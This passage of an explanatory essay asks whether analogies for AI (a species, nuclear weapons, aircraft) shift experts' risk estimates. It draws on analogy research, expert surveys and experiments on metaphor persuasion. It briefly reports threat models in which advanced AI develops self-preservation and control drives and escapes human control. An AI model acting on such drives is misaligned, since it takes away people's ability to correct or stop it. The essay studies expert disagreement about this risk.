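# Do analogies change experts' minds about AI risk, or entrench the views they already hold?

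## What analogies are and what counts as changing a mind

People who argue about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often use analogies. Someone who goes to three talks in a week might hear AI compared to a new species, to nuclear weapons and to an aircraft. She could reasonably draw a different conclusion from each talk, even though all three describe the same technology.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, gives a version of the species analogy in an interview covered by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA in *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом* (2026). He argues that a species is something that maintains its own complexity and copies itself. AI can copy itself, so he says people should think of superintelligent AI (AI that outperforms humans at everything) as a species, not just a tool. Humans keep horses because they are useful or pleasant to have around, and kill ants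 that get in the way. The listener concludes that humans could lose control of the planet.

The nuclear comparison draws her attention to governments. *AI is Like…*, the Institute for Law & AI's review of 55 analogies for AI, associates it with races between states and with proliferation, the spread of a weapon to more countries. If she compares AI to aircraft instead, she thinks of engineers. Yann LeCun, the AI researcher who founded AMI Labs, says in TIME's *Yann LeCun* that airliners became very safe through "decades of fine tuning and careful engineering". On that view, AI needs patient, skilled work, not panic.

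The familiar thing does not determine the conclusion by itself, though. Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) also mentions aviation, but while arguing that markets and institutions adapt too slowly for AI to turn out safe by default. In Euronews' *AI could create a 'silicon species' that rivals humans, Microsoft chief warns* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, warns of a rival to humanity as he criticizes the practice of treating AI like an ethical human.

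Whether such comparisons change experts' beliefs or mainly serve views they already hold depends on what counts as an analogy and what counts as a change of mind.

### The parts of an analogy

An analogy compares two things, or two systems of things, and highlights respects in which they seem alike. The familiar side is the *source* and the side under discussion is the *target*. In Tegmark's case the source is the relation between humans and other animals, and the target is the relation between superintelligent AI and humans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives the usual form of the argument:

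1. The source is similar to the target in certain known respects.
2. The source has some further feature.
3. Therefore the target has that feature too, or something like it.

The conclusion does not follow with certainty. The premises give it some support, and how much varies enormously from case to case.

A *mapping* is the stated pairing of parts and relations in the source with parts and relations in the target. In the ant comparison, the AI takes the place of the humans and the humans take the place of the ants. In Tegmark's example, robots want California for data centres, and the people who live there object to the demolition of their houses. The paired items need not look alike. The psychologist Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines analogy as requiring the same system of relations to hold across different elements. The ant comparison claims only that humans could come to have the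 same relation to something else that ants now have to humans.

After making the mapping, the listener fills in what is missing on the target side. Gentner and Smith (2012), in *Analogical Reasoning*, call each addition a candidate inference. People carry over only what seems connected to the shared structure, so nobody who hears that AI resembles an aircraft concludes that AI has wings. Gentner stresses that they then have to check each inference against what they know of the target, because it may be wrong.

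A *disanalogy* is a difference between source and target that bears on the conclusion. The fact that aircraft are made of metal is a difference but not a disanalogy, because LeCun's reasoning doesn't depend on it. After a plane crash, there are still investigators who can study the wreckage. If an AI failure might leave nobody able to learn from it, that difference could be a serious disanalogy.

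The economist John Maynard Keynes used the term "neutral analogy" for features of the source when nobody yet knows whether the target shares them. Much of the disagreement about AI concerns such features. For example, animals have drives of their own, and future AI systems may or may not. Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), and 51% agreed that self-preservation and control drives will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AIs. An expert who rejects that statement has little reason to accept the species analogy, however vivid it is.

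### Metaphors, examples and reference classes

A *metaphor* implies a comparison without working it out, as when someone calls a chatbot a parrot. It becomes an analogy when the speaker states what corresponds to what and draws a conclusion about the chatbot. In practice the line is blurry. The Institute for Law & AI says that an analogy has "a resulting predictive or explanatory effect", but then uses the two words more or less interchangeably, on the grounds that people seem to process both in similar ways.

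An *example* is a case of the thing itself. Tegmark also cites a recent incident on the AI platform Hugging Face in which, he says, AI agents found one another, cooperated and quarrelled. This is evidence about AI itself, whether strong or weak, so the audience doesn't have to map it from another domain. When a speaker uses both examples and analogies and listeners change their minds, it is hard to tell which persuaded them.

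A *reference class* is a set of past cases that a forecaster uses to estimate how often something happens. Suppose someone lists 50 powerful new technologies and finds that 2 of them led to a disaster of a certain size, which gives a starting estimate of 4% for the next one. The aircraft might be one entry in the list, but the estimate comes from the count, so the argument is then about which cases belong in the list.

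Some comparisons that sound like analogies only compare how important things are. A 2023 statement by prominent AI scientists and other public figures, which Field quotes, calls for treating extinction risk from AI as a priority alongside "pandemics and nuclear war". It puts AI in the same category of importance as nuclear war without claiming that AI works like a bomb.

### Four uses of an analogy

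People use analogies to explain, to suggest a hypothesis, to justify a view and to predict.

Explanation is the most modest use of an analogy. A teacher might tell students that an electric circuit is like a plumbing system to help them picture current as flowing water. The teacher already knows how circuits work and is not offering the comparison as evidence.

A scientist who uses an analogy to suggest a hypothesis does not yet know whether it is true. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing compounds as treatments for spasms and noticed that one of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might share morphine's narcotic effects. The analogy was a reason to test meperidine as a painkiller, but the evidence that it was effective came from tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and finally humans.

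Justification is more demanding, because the comparison itself has to support the conclusion. Courts routinely use analogies this way. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a consumer who fell ill from a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer. Judges later extended the principle to a firm whose negligent repairs caused a lift to collapse. They refused to extend it to a workman injured by a defective crane, and the deciding disanalogy was that he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects. In the AI debate it is often less clear that anyone has shown that the comparison supports the conclusion, and the researcher Matthew Barnett complains that people mistake analogies for arguments.

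Analogies are easiest to refute when they are used to make predictions, because events can prove the predictions wrong. Engineers can predict the stresses in a planned structure by measuring water in a system of pipes, because equations of the same form govern both. LeCun also predicts by analogy. In remarks quoted in the forum post *yann lecun on agi and ai safety*, he expects iterative refinement to make AI safe, as it did cars and airplanes, with mistakes that may hurt some people but "will not wipe out humanity". His forecast could still be right, but no shared equation supports it, so it needs support from elsewhere.

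The uses become harder to separate over time. For many years, some nineteenth-century physicists treated atoms like tuning forks and searched the light that atoms give off for musical harmonics. Quantum theory eventually explained those spectra in an entirely different way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a worse possibility, in which a misleading analogy persists because researchers keep producing data that fit it.

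An analogy can work in at least two senses. Its *persuasive value* is how far it shifts an audience's views, and its *predictive value* is how far the expectations people draw from it turn out to be true. The tuning forks had plenty of persuasive value but rather little predictive value.

### The dispute over existential risk

In discussions of AI, researchers use "existential risk" to mean a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. In *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Scribner (2026) describes two broad routes, in which people either turn very powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of it. Experts disagree about how likely these outcomes are. They often state their views as a *P(doom)*, a person's estimate of the probability that advanced AI will cause an existential catastrophe.

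The figures vary widely. The AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy has given 99.99%. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has given 10% to 25%, and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton 10% to 20%. LeCun considers any number a wild guess but thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton, too, told CNN that people who offer such estimates are "just giving you their gut feeling".

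People who give a probability of "doom" are also not all answering the same question. Some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The estimate in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) concerns everyone's death, whereas Amodei's concerns a catastrophic outcome. Time frames also differ, and some people assume that superintelligence arrives while others include the chance that it never does. Two experts can therefore give different numbers while agreeing about what is likely to happen, and one expert's number can change between interviews because the interviewer asked a different question.

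Field found that experts' opinions fall into two clusters. Experts in one see AI as a controllable tool, comparable to other software, while experts in the other see future AI as an uncontrollable agent, more comparable to a species. This correlation cannot show whether the comparison shaped the experts' opinions or they chose a comparison that fit opinions they already held. Finding out requires observing people before and after they hear an analogy.

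### Four possible results

Imagine a sceptic who puts P(doom) at 2% and a worried expert who puts it at 40%. Each also gives a range in which they expect their estimate to stay after another month of study. A narrow range means high confidence. Both then hear the species analogy. The numbers below are invented.

| | Sceptic | Worried expert |
|---|---|---|
| Before the analogy | 2% (range 0.5–10%) | 40% (range 20–65%) |
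| After: the view moves | 6% (1–15%) | 42% (20–65%) |
| After: nothing changes | 2% (0.5–10%) | 40% (20–65%) |
| After: confidence rises without movement | 2% (1–3%) | 40% (35–45%) |
| After: the two move apart | 1% (0.2–5%) | 55% (30–75%) |

*Entrenchment* means becoming more confident in a view one already held, or adopting a more extreme form of it. Both experts become entrenched when their ranges shrink around unchanged estimates, or when the sceptic drops to 1% and the worried expert climbs to 55%. *Polarisation* means that groups move further apart after meeting the same argument or evidence. It does not require both groups to become entrenched. Even if the sceptic had stayed at 2%, the worried expert's rise to 55% would have widened the gap.

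An unchanged estimate does not show that an analogy has entrenched an expert's view. An expert may stay at 2% because she heard the analogy years ago and has already taken account of it. She may think the analogy is poor, in which case she is right not to move. Or her estimate may have changed too little to show up on a questionnaire with only five boxes. Averages can hide even large shifts when they cancel out. If the sceptic falls from 2% to 1% and the worried expert rises from 40% to 41%, their average stays at 21%, and a study that reports only the average will show no effect.

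The choice of scale matters too, because studies that count percentage points will tend to miss changes among sceptics. Going from 2% to 1% is a change of only one percentage point, but it cuts the odds by about half, from 1 to 49 down to 1 to 99. Halving the worried expert's odds would take her from 40% to 25%.

Some effects of an analogy don't show up in probability estimates. Philosophers distinguish between two senses of "plausible": fairly probable, and worth looking into. After hearing a good analogy, a sceptic who had refused to read about loss of control might assign a student to work on the problem, yet still put its probability at 2%. Whether that counts as a changed mind depends partly on the definition, but researchers will miss the effect if they don't ask about it.

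### Measuring the difference

Each result needs its own measurements. To detect movement, a researcher needs to ask the same precisely worded question before and after the analogy, or compare two similar groups, only one of which hears it. Detecting rising confidence requires a separate question about confidence. To detect polarisation, the researcher must record people's starting views and report results for sceptics and worried experts separately. A claim that nothing changed means little unless the study was large and sensitive enough to detect a change. A follow-up some weeks later helps in every case, because a change of mind can be temporary.

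A change between people's before and after answers does not on its own show that the material under test caused it. People give slightly different answers when asked twice, those who gave extreme answers tend to move back towards the middle, and alarming news may arrive in between. A *control group* answers the same questions at the same times without receiving the material, so the researcher can subtract the change in its answers from the change in the other group's.

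*Random assignment* means assigning people to groups by chance. If people chose their own reading, those already worried about AI might pick the alarming essay, and the researcher would mistake their prior opinions for the essay's effect. Random assignment prevents systematic differences between the groups. Accidental differences remain, but they tend to be smaller in larger groups.

Field's survey has all of these parts. The experts rated nine statements on a five-point scale, read a randomly assigned passage and rated the statements again. Three of the four passages were warnings by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, a WIRED article about AI that mentioned neither human-level AI nor existential risk, served as the baseline.

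An *effect size* measures how large a difference is, not whether chance could explain it. The measure *d* is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual answers. A *d* of 0.2 is small. Answers to Field's statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated had a standard deviation of 1.19 points, so a *d* of 0.2 would be a shift of about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. About 58% of the people who read the passage would score beyond the control group's average, compared with 50% if the passage had no effect. *r* is a correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1. An *r* of 0.1 is small and, with two groups of equal size, corresponds to a *d* of about 0.2.

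Detecting small effects requires many participants. Splitting 111 people four ways leaves about 28 for each passage, and a simple comparison of two such groups has a good chance of detecting an effect only if *d* is roughly 0.75 or more. Using the earlier ratings makes the comparison somewhat more sensitive, but it would probably still miss a real effect of 0.2.

What the control group reads also determines which effect a study measures. If one group reads an essay containing an analogy and the other reads an unrelated article, any difference between them reflects the effect of the whole essay, including its facts, its tone and its author's reputation. To isolate the analogy's effect, a study has to give the control group the same argument without the analogy.

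## How people find and apply analogies: laboratory studies

Since around 1980, psychologists have isolated the effect of analogies using puzzles, not opinions about AI. They usually give some students a story, give others an unrelated story or none, and count how many in each group then solve a problem with the same underlying solution as the first story. A high success rate doesn't mean that an analogy would persuade a sceptic, because people can check the answer to a puzzle and have no reputation at stake in solving it. The studies do show when people think of an analogy and how they use it.

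### Structure-mapping

In *Structure-Mapping*, Gentner (1983) proposed what is now the standard account of how people understand an analogy. She distinguishes attributes of single objects (the aircraft is metal) from relations between objects (the engineers repair the aircraft). Some relations connect other relations (the engineers changed the design because the aircraft crashed). According to the theory, people mostly ignore attributes and carry over relations, and they prefer relations that belong to a connected system, such as a chain of causes. Gentner calls this preference *systematicity*. These rules depend only on how a person's knowledge is structured, so they should apply in the same way to any subject, whether tumours or trade policy.

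LeCun's comparison of AI with airliners is an example. In the first step, *retrieval*, the familiar case comes to mind. LeCun had to think of aviation himself, but his audience doesn't, because he supplies it. The second step, *alignment*, produces the mapping by matching each thing in the source (airliners) with one counterpart in the target (AI).

| Aircraft (source) | AI (target) |
|---|---|
| Engineers build an aircraft | Developers build an AI model |
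| The aircraft crashes | The model does harm |
| Investigators find the cause | Researchers find the cause |
| Knowing the cause, engineers fix the design | Knowing the cause, developers fix the model |
| After many such fixes, flying is very safe | *After many such fixes, AI will be very safe* |

The third step is the *projection* of candidate inferences. A listener who already believes the first four rows about AI adds the last one because it completes the chain, but she still has to check it against what she knows about AI. Gentner's 2025 review adds that an inference must be consistent with the rest of the mapping and, if she is pursuing a goal, relevant to it.

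An AI researcher might well object to the third row, arguing that developers often can't work out why a model misbehaved. Gentner calls this kind of mismatch an alignable difference, meaning that it occupies the same place in both structures. People tend to notice such differences once they have lined up the two cases, so making an analogy explicit also makes it easier to attack.

In experiments, people asked to predict new facts about a target favoured facts that followed from a causal chain it shared with the source over equally plausible facts that stood alone. This preference for systematicity has a drawback, because a comparison with a good causal story may seem stronger than a list of resemblances whether or not the story is true of the target.

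### The radiation problem

The best-known experiments use a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A doctor must use rays to destroy a stomach tumour that surgeons can't operate on. Strong rays would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, while weak rays would harm neither the tissue nor the tumour. A good solution is to aim many weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once, so that they add up only where they meet. Only 2 of Duncker's 42 subjects thought of this, both after prompting.

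In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) wrote a story with the same solution. A general wants to capture a fortress in the middle of a country. Many roads lead to it, but all are mined, and a large force would set off the mines. So he splits his army into small groups, which march down different roads and arrive together.

In an experiment with 142 students, 8% of those who read no story found the converging-rays solution. Among those who read the fortress story and were told it might contain a hint, 76% found at least a partial version. A third group read about a general who sends his troops down the same roads to stage a parade for a dictator. His problem has little in common with the doctor's, and 49% of this group succeeded.

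Far fewer students solved the problem without the hint. Gick and Holyoak had 27 other students memorise three stories, including the one about the fortress, supposedly to test their recall. A few minutes later the students got the radiation problem. Twelve of them read a hint that one of the stories might help, and 11 of those found the solution. Only 3 of the 15 who got no hint found it, and probably only one of those three had noticed the connection. Both groups remembered the story equally well. Nearly all the students without a hint had the analogy in memory but didn't think of using it.

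These groups are tiny, but the hint has a large effect, and Bauernschmidt later replicated its benefit in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*. Holyoak and Koh (1987), in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, put the typical success rates at about 10% with no story, 30% with a story, and 75% with a story and a hint.

Another of the 1980 experiments, with only ten students per group, is perhaps more relevant to arguments about AI. Gick and Holyoak kept the general's problem the same and changed how he solved it. When he found a road without mines, 70% of the students suggested sending the rays down the oesophagus, compared with 20% of everyone else. When he dug a tunnel, 80% suggested some kind of operation, compared with 43% of the others, even though operating is impossible in the puzzle. Most of the students who proposed an operation had doubts about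 it. Still, changing only the story's ending led students to different proposals, and the tunnel ending led them towards a bad one.

The better a story worked as an analogy, the fewer other solutions people proposed. In the larger experiment, 28% of the students without a story suggested shielding the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive to the rays, compared with 2% of those who had read about the fortress.

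### Comparing two stories

In 1983 Gick and Holyoak gave students two stories, the second about a fire chief who has a ring of people throw buckets of water at a blaze all at once. The students wrote down how the stories were similar and then attempted the radiation problem. They found the solution more often than students who had read only one relevant story, before and after a hint. Those who described the shared principle well were the most likely to succeed.

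Two examples seem to help more than one only when people compare them. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, asked only some of the students to compare two relevant stories. Before any hint, 47% of those who compared them solved the problem, versus 16% of those who read both without comparing them. The latter did no better than students who compared one relevant story with an irrelevant one.

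In a second experiment, the benefit largely disappeared when students spent half an hour on an unrelated questionnaire between the stories and the problem. Only 11% of those who had compared the stories solved it unaided, and after a week only 7% did, about what one would expect from people who had read no story. With a hint, the totals rose to 71% and 47%, so the knowledge hadn't been lost. Catrambone and Holyoak did eventually get students to use the analogy unprompted after a week, but it took three stories, detailed questions about their common structure and a reworded problem.

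### Why the wrong cases come to mind

Holyoak and Koh studied what makes people think of one past case rather than another. They used a story about an expensive light bulb with a broken filament. A strong laser could mend the filament but would shatter the glass, so the solution is again to use several weak beams from different directions. Lasers are much more like the X-rays in the radiation problem than armies are. Some students had read the radiation problem in their psychology textbook three to seven days earlier. Without any hint, 81% of them solved the light-bulb problem, compared with 10% of students whose textbooks left it out.

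In Holyoak and Koh's second experiment, students read the light-bulb story and then tried the radiation problem. Some versions of the story replaced the lasers with ultrasound, which is a surface change. Others changed why the scientists used several beams, so that they did it because no single machine was strong enough rather than to protect fragile glass. This is a structural change because it removes the conflict that the doctor also faces.

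| Version of the light-bulb story | Solved before the hint | Solved in total |
|---|---|---|
| Lasers, fragile glass | 69% | 75% |
| Ultrasound, fragile glass | 38% | 81% |
| Lasers, machines too weak | 33% | 60% |
| Ultrasound, machines too weak | 13% | 47% |

Before the hint, both changes hurt the students' performance about equally. Once the students knew that the story was relevant, whether it involved lasers or ultrasound hardly mattered (68% against 64% overall), but the structural change still hurt their performance (78% against 54%).

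Retrieval therefore depends heavily on resemblances that have no bearing on whether an inference is sound. *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer* also reports that surface likeness brings a past case to mind, while people judge the soundness of a comparison by its shared relations. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009), in *Reviving inert knowledge*, conclude that most remindings are based on similarities such as those between characters and settings. Someone who sees a humanoid robot will probably think of robots in films. She might learn more about how an AI system could go wrong from a hospital that meets its waiting-time target by refusing difficult patients, but the hospital looks nothing like a robot.

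Some psychologists think laboratory studies underestimate how well people use analogies, because people don't care much about a story that an experimenter made up. Isabelle Blanchette and Kevin Dunbar let people choose their own analogies while arguing about a government deficit, and many of the analogies came from well outside politics and economics. People also produced far more analogies when making an argument than in a memory task.

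Trench and Minervino (2014), in *The Role of Surface Similarity in Analogical Retrieval*, saw a problem with this evidence because people who need an analogy for an argument can invent one, so their analogies don't show what they would remember. They therefore asked participants to argue by analogy about a new situation whose plot paralleled a film they had already seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. Gentner reports that 70% used the film when the situation also resembled it on the surface, and 30% when it did not. Minervino and Trench (2024), in *Surface matches prevail over distant analogs during retrieval*, addressed the complaint about dull stories and again found that people retrieved surface matches more often than distant analogs.

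Still, sceptics of the laboratory studies have a point. A rate of 30% is far from zero, and in a public debate it doesn't matter much whether the speaker remembered an analogy or made it up to fit her conclusion, because the audience hears it either way.

### What expertise changes

Nearly all the participants in the studies described so far were students with no special knowledge of the subject. Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, asked physics PhD students and undergraduates to sort textbook problems. The undergraduates tended to group all the inclined-plane problems together. The PhD students sorted by the principle that solves the problem, such as conservation of energy, so they grouped problems that looked quite different. According to Wolf (2012), in *Expert and Novice Categorization of Introductory Physics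 Problems*, the study prompted many follow-ups inside and outside physics.

Surface features can mislead even experts. In *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre asked people whether two mechanics problems would have similar solutions. The experts relied mainly on deep structure but did clearly worse when surface features interfered.

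Holyoak and Koh expected that experts would also be better at finding useful analogies in other fields, since they know which features of a problem matter. Gentner's review supports a narrower claim, that people get better at retrieving cases by their relations as they gain expertise in a domain. She suggests that learning a field's technical terms helps. For example, a physicist who knows the phrase "conservation of energy" can remember a spring and a roller coaster as examples of the same principle. It isn't clear that the phrase would help her recall relevant cases from the history of arms control.

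Dunbar's observations of scientists also suggest that expertise mostly helps people find analogies within their own field. He sat in on molecular biology laboratory meetings and recorded how the researchers reasoned. They often used analogies, but mostly to nearby cases, such as a similar experiment or a related organism. These are more useful to a biologist with a failed experiment than a story about an unrelated subject. However, Dunbar was watching people solve technical problems, and the same biologists might have used more distant comparisons to explain their work to a journalist.

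### What this predicts for AI experts

None of these studies tested AI experts on AI risk, so applying the results to them is inference. AI experts are unusual in that they know the target of the analogy, AI, well, but few have studied evolutionary biology, nuclear history or aviation in any depth.

When experts come up with analogies for their own technical work, they should mostly think of nearby cases like earlier models or other software. The experts in Field's survey who compare AI to ordinary software might be doing just that. Distant analogies will more often come from someone making a case. That person points out the analogy, as the hint did in the experiments, so the listener has little trouble retrieving it and only has to apply it.

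A machine learning researcher should be good at checking the AI side of an analogy. She will probably notice if a speaker assumes that developers can inspect a model the way investigators inspect wreckage. On the other side, she is closer to the undergraduates sorting physics problems, and may know only a popular version of how aviation became safe or how governments controlled nuclear weapons. If the speaker leaves out an important cause that she doesn't know about, the analogy may look complete to her.

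The crowding-out effect may also apply to a researcher who has thought about AI in terms of one analogy for ten years. She might find it hard to come up with risks or safeguards that have no counterpart in that analogy. This is more speculative, because the students had only just read their story and had a few minutes to work on the problem.

Researchers could easily test some of this by giving the same evolutionary analogy to machine learning researchers and evolutionary biologists and asking both groups to list its faults. If the inference is right, the machine learning researchers will mostly object to its assumptions about AI, and the biologists to its assumptions about evolution.

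## Experiments on whether analogies persuade the public

Political questions resemble the dispute over AI more than puzzles like the radiation problem do, because people already have opinions and nobody can look up who is right. Psychologists and political scientists have run more than a hundred experiments in which people read a message with or without a comparison and then give their views. Nearly all the participants are students or members of the public, so the results are only indirect evidence about experts.

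### Crime as a beast or a virus

*Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011) reports the best-known of these experiments. In it, 485 students read a short report about crime in Addison, an invented American city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and lurking in every neighbourhood, and half that it was a virus infecting the city and plaguing every neighbourhood. The reports were otherwise identical, with the same statistics showing murders rising from 330 to over 500 in three years. The students then wrote down what Addison should do.

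Another 28 people had already said how they would deal with a real animal or a real virus in a city. They wanted to hunt the animal down and kill or cage it, but to find the source of the virus and stop its spread. Thibodeau and Boroditsky expected the students to carry these remedies over to crime, and sorted the students' answers into enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, and reform, such as better schools or less poverty. Of the students who read crime described as a beast, 74% proposed enforcement, compared with 56% of those who read it described as a virus.

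The gap was 18 percentage points, and the students seemed unaware that the metaphor had caused it. When asked which part of the report had influenced them most, only 3% picked the metaphor. Most picked the statistics, which were identical in both versions.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky then ran four more experiments online. A single word was enough to produce the effect. After reading that crime was "a beast" ravaging the city, 71% of people proposed enforcement, compared with 54% when the word was "a virus". But the word had to describe crime. When people instead gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report that contained neither word, the two groups gave almost the same answers.

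The position of the metaphor also mattered. When it came at the start of the report, 40% of the beast group and 22% of the virus group wanted to investigate the police or the prisons before making a recommendation. When it came in the last sentence, the difference disappeared. Thibodeau and Boroditsky conclude that an early metaphor shapes how people read what follows. For example, the report said that the city's "defense systems have weakened", which has a different meaning depending on whether crime is described as a virus or a beast.

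These results fit Gentner's account of how people carry inferences from a source to a target. However, nobody in the report argued that crime resembles a virus, so participants had no stated comparison to object to. A speaker on AI risk usually states the comparison and draws the conclusion aloud, which gives a sceptic in the audience something to object to.

### A failed replication and a reply

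The original experiments that found an effect compared the two metaphors only with each other, not with a plain version of the report. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, added a group who read that crime was "a problem". They also wrote versions of the report without phrases like "defense systems have weakened", in case these added to the metaphor's effect. Participants ranked five measures, from more street patrols to job creation. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, had used the same list and found that the metaphor still had an effect when people could compare the options.

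Steen and colleagues found no effect of the metaphor in any of their four experiments. The first three had about 250 people each, divided among six versions of the report, and could easily have missed a small effect. The fourth had 1,026, which gave it roughly an 80% chance of detecting one. The researchers scored answers from 0, for people whose top two choices were both reforms, to 2, for people whose top two were both enforcement measures. The averages were 1.05 for the beast version, 1.09 for the virus version and 1.10 for the problem version.

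People did change their answers, but not because of the metaphor. Two of the experiments asked for preferences both before and after the report, and all the groups moved towards enforcement. In the American experiment, the average rose from 0.75 to 1.15. Steen and colleagues suggest that simply reading about rising crime had this effect. Part of the shift may also come from a difference in the questions, since the first asked about large cities in general and the second about Addison. A researcher who had tested only the beast version, before and after, would have credited the metaphor with a shift that plain wording also produced.

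Thibodeau and Boroditsky's reply, *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015), focused on one of the five measures, "neighborhood watch" programmes combined with community outreach. Both teams had counted it as enforcement because 35 people had rated it that way in 2011, but the 242 people Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked in 2014 rated it closer to reform. The change mattered a great deal because this measure was the most popular choice in the large experiment by Steen and colleagues. Once Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted it as reform, people who had read about a beast were about 5 percentage points more likely to choose enforcement, both in that experiment and in a new one with 526 people.

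Changing how answers count after seeing the data gives researchers a second chance to find an effect, so this alone would not be very convincing. But Thibodeau and Boroditsky also ran an experiment without the disputed option, asking 521 people to choose between street patrols and education. In the beast group, 61.0% chose patrols, compared with 53.4% in the virus group. If the metaphors made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 4% of the time. This is moderate evidence for an effect less than half the size of the original one.

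In the 2011 paper, the metaphor also made a bigger difference to people's answers than their party did, 18 to 22 points compared with 8 or 9. The reverse was true in the two-option experiment, where 71% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats chose patrols, a gap nearly three times as large as the one between the metaphors.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky also object to treating "problem" as a neutral word. People rated the severity of a crime "problem" at 58 out of 100, compared with almost 80 for a crime "beast" or "virus". The objection is fair, and it makes it hard to tell which of the metaphors moves people, or whether both do. But it can't explain why the beast and virus groups didn't differ from each other, and their reply relies on the recoding to address that.

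A German replication did little to settle the dispute. Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, gave a translated report to 115 students and graduates and concluded that they had reproduced the effect. But the result was significant only when they used a test that looks for a difference in one direction and excluded the 26% of answers that mixed enforcement and reform equally. The original study had included such answers. The most likely reading of the dispute is that the effect exists but is nearer to 5 or 8 points than to 18.

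### What the pooled results amount to

A meta-analysis averages the results of many experiments, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Sopory and Dillard's (2002) meta-analysis, *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor*, compared metaphorical messages with literal ones and found an average effect on attitudes of r = 0.07. A later meta-analysis of studies from 2001 to 2015 found r = 0.09. Both are below the usual threshold for a small effect.

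Suppose that 50 of every 100 people who read a literal message support a proposal. An r of 0.07 corresponds to a d of about 0.14, so the average reader of the metaphorical version is 0.14 standard deviations more favourable. If attitudes follow a bell curve, about 56 in 100 of these readers support the proposal, a gain of between five and six people. Assuming that nobody moves in the opposite direction, the other 94 give the same answer either way.

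A third meta-analysis, of 91 experiments with 34,783 participants, covered only political messages and found an overall effect of d = 0.11. It also separated metaphorical words from metaphorical concepts. An article that says the euro is "under fire" uses metaphorical words. An article that concentrates on who is ahead in an election uses a metaphorical concept, because it treats the election as a race, even if it never says "neck and neck". The table converts these results in the same way as before.

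| Comparison with a literal or non-metaphorical message | Effect | Supporters per 100, if 50 support the proposal otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Sopory and Dillard, overall | r = 0.07 | 56 |
| Studies from 2001 to 2015 | r = 0.09 | 57 |
| Political messages, metaphorical words | d = 0.04 | 52 |
| Political messages, metaphorical concepts | d = 0.22 | 59 |
| Sopory and Dillard, best conditions | r = 0.42 | 82 |

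A worked-out analogy is more like a metaphorical concept than a single metaphorical word, so the larger effect of concepts may be more relevant to analogies. Some of that larger effect, though, may come from differences in information rather than from metaphor. For example, an article about who is winning an election contains different information from an article about the candidates' policies. The effect of metaphorical concepts was also only about half as large on science and education topics, including climate change, as on other subjects. AI risk would probably belong with the science topics.

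The most tempting figure, in the last row of the table, is also the least reliable. Sopory and Dillard obtained it for a single, new, unextended metaphor about a familiar subject, placed near the start of a message. They had about 29 experiments and tested seven conditions that might matter, so only a few experiments can have met all of these requirements. An average from a few experiments can be high by chance, especially if researchers choose the conditions after seeing which ones gave the best results.

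Small effects are also normal in research on persuasive messages. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 design choices, such as whether to tell a story or stress gains rather than losses. The average effect of a choice was typically about r = 0.10. The range in which the next similar study's result would probably fall generally included negative values, so the version that works better on average can still do worse for a particular message.

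They warn that people often mistake a small effect in these experiments for a failure to persuade. The experiments compare one message with another, so a literal argument and a metaphorical one could each change an audience's views a lot, and the difference between them would still be close to zero.

### Missing studies

The averages may be too high because of publication bias. Researchers are more likely to write up an experiment that worked, and journals are more likely to accept it. One sign of this bias is that small studies report larger effects than big ones. A small study needs a large effect to reach statistical significance, so the small studies that get published are disproportionately those that happened to find one.

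In the meta-analysis of political messages, the 68 experiments from journals had a larger average effect (d = 0.13) than the 23 from dissertations, conference papers and a book chapter (d = 0.05). In the terms of the table, that is about 55 supporters in 100 compared with 52. The difference could be due to chance. A check for missing studies estimated that there was only one, and the spread of p-values gave no sign that researchers had tried out analyses until one worked. Publication bias probably accounts for some of the effect, but not all of it.

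### Historical analogies in foreign policy

Most of these experiments concern metaphors, not explicit analogies. Politicians often draw explicit analogies to past cases when they talk about war. In *Learning From Yesterday, Today*, Blair, Lendway and Schwartz (2024) tested how well these analogies persuade people in three experiments with 4,444 Americans. Each participant read about an imaginary crisis in 2030 and the president's response. Everyone who read about a given crisis saw the same response, but only some read a historical analogy supporting it.

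One experiment tested analogies in hypothetical foreign policy crises. In one crisis, China invaded Taiwan and the president proposed a strong military response. In one version, he explained that giving in to Hitler's territorial demands at Munich in 1938 had only led to further conquests. In another crisis, he blockaded a Chinese base in Panama and cited the Cuban Missile Crisis. In a third, he sent troops to protect the Rohingya minority in Myanmar and cited the war in Bosnia. On average, an analogy raised the share of people who thought the president had chosen the best strategy by 7.4 percentage points. The effect generally held for Democrats and Republicans, and for hawks and doves.

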